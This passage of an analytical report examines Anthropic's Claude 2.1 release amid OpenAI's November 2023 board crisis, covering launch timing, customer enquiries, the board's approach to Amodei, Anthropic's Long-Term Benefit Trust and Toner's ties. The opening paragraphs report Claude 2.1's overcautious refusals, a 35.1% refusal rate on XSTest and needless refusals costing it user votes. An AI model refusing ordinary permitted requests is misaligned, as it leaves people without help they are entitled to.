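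The 35.1% refusal rate comes from XSTest, which contains only prompts that an overcautious model is likely to misjudge, so Claude 2.1's rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. Anthropic's text gave no matching figure for Claude 2.0, so the 35.1% doesn't show whether the November update made the problem worse. Still, Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a model it was still selling, even if it wanted the next one to look good.

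Users' votes suggest that the long window did not make Claude 2.1 a better chatbot than its rivals. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) ranked models by asking people which of two answers they preferred. In early December it rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1217, Claude 2.1 at 1118 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much cheaper OpenAI model, at 1112. Under the rating formula, the 99-point gap means people would choose GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 2.1 about 64% of the time, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were practically level. The votes covered everyday requests such as stories and programming advice, where a 500-page window was little help and a needless refusal would have lost Claude the vote.

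## What did Anthropic say and do in public, and what did commentators read into it?

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 during the board crisis and otherwise said very little in public. So commentators relied on the launch date, reports that Amodei had turned down OpenAI's board and, later, connections between Anthropic's founders and one of OpenAI's directors. Some concluded that Anthropic was exploiting a rival's trouble. Anthropic probably benefited, but there seems to be no public evidence that it moved the launch to do so.

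### What Anthropic said

Anthropic presented the release as a response to customer demand. In a passage reproduced in Synthedia's *Anthropic's Claude 2.1 LLM Has a 200K Context Window*, it wrote that users had "asked for larger context windows and more accurate outputs" for work on long documents, and that it had added tool use "by popular demand". The announcement did not mention OpenAI.

Journalists writing about Anthropic that week had little comment from the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* relayed the news of Amodei's refusal and included no comment from Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic seizes the moment unveiling Claude 2.1 as OpenAI implodes* called the launch a "savvy strategic move" by Amodei but quoted no one at the company.

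The silence has some ordinary explanations. Companies rarely discuss merger talks in public. The terms of the 2020 split had also barred each side from disparaging the other, though it is unclear whether that promise still applied. And Anthropic had little to gain from commenting on a crisis that was already bringing it customers. By contrast, Fortune (2023) reported that on Monday Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who moved to his company.

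### Did Anthropic time the launch to the crisis?

VentureBeat stated outright that Anthropic was "seizing the moment" to present itself as a stable alternative to OpenAI, and that the timing "couldn't be better". Other outlets were more careful. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases its latest LLM Claude 2.1 as OpenAI self-destructs* suggested only that the launch "could be a strategic move". Engadget's *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt* left the question open with the phrase "Coincidentally or not".

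The only evidence offered for deliberate timing is that the release coincided with the crisis. VentureBeat, The Decoder and Synthedia gave no earlier planned release date and cited nobody who knew how Anthropic had chosen 21 November. VentureBeat showed that the timing suited Anthropic, but wrote as if Amodei had planned it. It also accepted Anthropic's claims about the product, telling businesses that Claude 2.1 could "reliably parse lengthy inputs" on the same day that Kamradt's test found otherwise.

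Anthropic can't have prepared the whole release in the four days after Altman's dismissal. It had trained the underlying model for the longer context window months before, and it had to evaluate the new version and write up the results. It also gave Kamradt early access, which let him publish his test on launch day, but he could have received that access after the crisis began. Even if the model was ready early, Anthropic could have chosen the release date later, since it had held back a working chatbot in 2022.

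GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced about two weeks earlier, explains the contents of the release better than the crisis does. Willison (2023) wrote in *22nd November 2023* that Claude had lost "one of its key differentiators" when OpenAI's model overtook its context window, and greeted the new version with "Claude is back!" Synthedia thought the longer window was aimed at valuable customers in finance and software who might otherwise have tried GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's other changes were also responses to OpenAI, which had made its models easier to connect to outside tools that month. Anthropic also cut its prices below those of GPT-4 Turbo. It would have wanted to release all of this quickly even if Altman had kept his job.

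Anthropic may also have chosen that Tuesday because of other events. Thanksgiving fell on Thursday 23 November, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, opened its annual cloud convention in Las Vegas the following Monday. If Anthropic wanted to release the model before the convention, it had few working days left.

Anthropic had most likely planned a reply to GPT-4 Turbo and saw no reason to postpone it when OpenAI's crisis began. It may still have moved the launch forward by a few days. Internal schedules or staff testimony could show whether it did, but none seem to be public.

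### Customers looking for a backup

On Monday 20 November, The Information published a story headlined *OpenAI's Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google*. According to Fortune, the story found that about 100 OpenAI customers had approached Anthropic, and that others had contacted Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller AI company.

McKay's *OpenAI Customers Exploring Alternatives Amid Company Crisis* reported that Anthropic received over 100 enquiries in one weekend, citing a single source "familiar with the situation". Synthedia and The Decoder also wrote "more than 100", but all three articles probably repeat the same count, so they don't confirm one another. The source probably worked at Anthropic or had close contact with people who did, and the figure made the company look good. It could still be true, but it doesn't show how many enquiries led to signed contracts.

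McKay wrote that Anthropic and other rivals were "aggressively courting" OpenAI's clients, but the figure he gave is for customers who contacted Anthropic, not customers Anthropic contacted. Both may have happened that weekend, though only the courting would support a charge of opportunism.

Some customers thinking of leaving OpenAI may have wanted to keep using its models. The Information's headline included Microsoft among the alternatives, and Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so a customer could move to a more stable supplier and keep the same technology.

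Anthropic may also have been unable to serve everyone who asked. A reader commenting on Synthedia's article complained that Anthropic's developer service was still in a closed trial, and said they had applied for access every month or so without getting even an email. This is one person's experience, but it fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic was rushing to win over OpenAI's customers.

Later reporting suggests the effect was modest. The payments news site PYMNTS, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the crisis had strengthened an existing trend of companies buying AI from several suppliers and looking for cheaper, more specialised tools than OpenAI's. *OpenAI turmoil pushes customers to diversify*, which appears to be a repost of the same Journal story, adds that companies were considering backups, and that some might move future work elsewhere, but that they were not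 dropping OpenAI outright.

Manyam Mallela, who is quoted there, is a co-founder of Blueshift, which sells AI marketing software. When worried clients called the company in the days after the crisis, he told them that its software let them switch from OpenAI to models developed by Amazon's cloud division. He said losing access to a model was "almost like not having power". His clients wanted a second supplier, and Anthropic was only one of the options. Amazon promoted alternatives to OpenAI at its Las Vegas convention, which observers took as a criticism of both OpenAI and Microsoft.

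### Why Amodei might have been a logical choice

Stephanie Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information on 21 November carried the headline "Anthropic Goes It Alone". She argued that Amodei was a logical choice because the fear of rapid commercialisation that had led him to leave OpenAI had returned in the months before Altman's dismissal. Directors who shared that fear would have found in Amodei a former insider who had already acted on it.

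But safety may not have been the reason for the firing, as Shear's denial suggests. According to a Business Insider report relayed by The Decoder, Sutskever gave unhappy employees two possible explanations at a meeting. Altman had supposedly assigned the same project to two people, and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. These are complaints about honesty and management. Amodei might have appealed to the directors on those grounds too, since he had stopped trusting Altman years earlier, but resolving such complaints did not require a chief executive with his views on safety.

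The Decoder wrote that the board turned to Friedman and Wang only after Amodei had refused, which would make Amodei the directors' first choice from outside the company. But The Decoder was summarising The Information's reporting, and it described Friedman as GitHub's current chief executive, a post he had left, so the order of events it gives may just be a loose paraphrase.

The approach showed how much Anthropic's position had improved within days. The Decoder placed the company in the second tier of the industry and reported that it had recently sought a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, compared with $80 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI. At those valuations, Amodei was turning down the leadership of a company worth about three times as much as his own. But The Decoder expected OpenAI to lose much of its value if Altman did not return, so the offer was worth much less than the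 valuation suggested.

"Goes It Alone" describes the result well, but it doesn't establish that Amodei refused in order to keep Anthropic independent. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited by a merger and raised practical obstacles, which suggests that they may have considered it on its merits. Anthropic's independence was also limited, because it needed Google's and Amazon's money to compete with OpenAI.

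### Was Anthropic better governed?

VentureBeat called Anthropic the "less drama-prone option", and Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI in a crisis while Anthropic releases an improved Claude chatbot* contrasted Anthropic's new product with OpenAI's repeated changes of leadership. But one week without visible turmoil is weak evidence of good governance. VentureBeat based its judgment on the disorder at OpenAI and Anthropic's reputation for safety, and did not discuss who could dismiss Amodei.

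A better argument would start with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the design Anthropic published in September 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, a minority at first and a majority within about four years. The trustees choose their own successors. Ordinary shareholders elect other directors, and a large enough majority of these shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

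This arrangement might have prevented one of OpenAI's problems in 2023, when its directors deadlocked over filling vacancies. At Anthropic, people outside the board choose the directors, so a dispute among directors would not necessarily leave seats empty. Investors also have a say in who the directors are, which Microsoft did not have at OpenAI.

But OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still gave way, because nearly all the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Trustees who elect directors can't stop employees from leaving any more than OpenAI's directors could. Anthropic also had a powerful partner in Amazon. Synthedia had reported that their deal committed Anthropic to training and running its models mainly on Amazon's cloud. If Anthropic's directors had dismissed Amodei against his staff's wishes, Amazon could have offered every employee a job, as Microsoft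 did at OpenAI.

The directors were partly responsible for the failure at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, which was a major misjudgement. Better-prepared directors might have succeeded under OpenAI's rules, and directors chosen by a trust could make the same mistake.

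The shareholders' power to change the trust could protect Anthropic from trustees who acted as rashly as OpenAI's board. But it also weakens the trustees when it matters most, in a conflict between safety and the shareholders' profits. How much it weakens them depends on the size of the majority the shareholders need, which Anthropic's 2023 description did not give.

The trust was still untested in November 2023. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, a year later. The board crisis therefore revealed a weakness in OpenAI's structure but did not show that Anthropic's would have held up better.

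### Toner's connections to Anthropic

In the Sutskever deposition, Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, traced Toner's connections to Anthropic's founders through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky.

| Connection Eddy asked about | Sutskever's answer |
|---|---|
| Toner was once associated with Open Philanthropy | He had "vague knowledge" of it |
| Open Philanthropy is associated with Karnofsky | He believed so, or that it once was |
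| Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei | Yes |
| Daniela and Dario Amodei are siblings, and both work at Anthropic | Yes |
| Karnofsky is also associated with Anthropic | He was not sure, but believed this had been true at some point |

Eddy next asked about Toner's October 2023 paper and its praise of Anthropic. Later she asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic during the crisis. The order of her questions suggests she was accusing Toner of favouring Anthropic while a director of OpenAI, though she never said so openly. Eddy had also asked where Toner and McCauley lived and how often they came to OpenAI's offices, which would help to portray them as outsiders. Sutskever's lawyer objected that this line of questioning was irrelevant and a waste of time.

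The connections were real, but Sutskever was poorly placed to explain their significance. He could confirm a marriage and a family relationship, but he had not dealt with Toner very often in 2023 and said nothing about her motives. Karnofsky also had ties to both companies, having once sat on OpenAI's board, but he did not join Anthropic's staff until 2025, more than a year after the crisis. In the questioning, Eddy identified no financial interest that Toner had in Anthropic.

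These ties might help explain why the directors thought of Anthropic once they needed a new chief executive, but they do much less to explain why Altman lost his job. Toner cast one of the four votes that removed him, and Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who had asked him to write the memo against Altman.

The merger talks are different because Toner was helping to decide whether Anthropic's leaders should run OpenAI. A careful board would have discussed her connections before taking that call. There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI's directors did.
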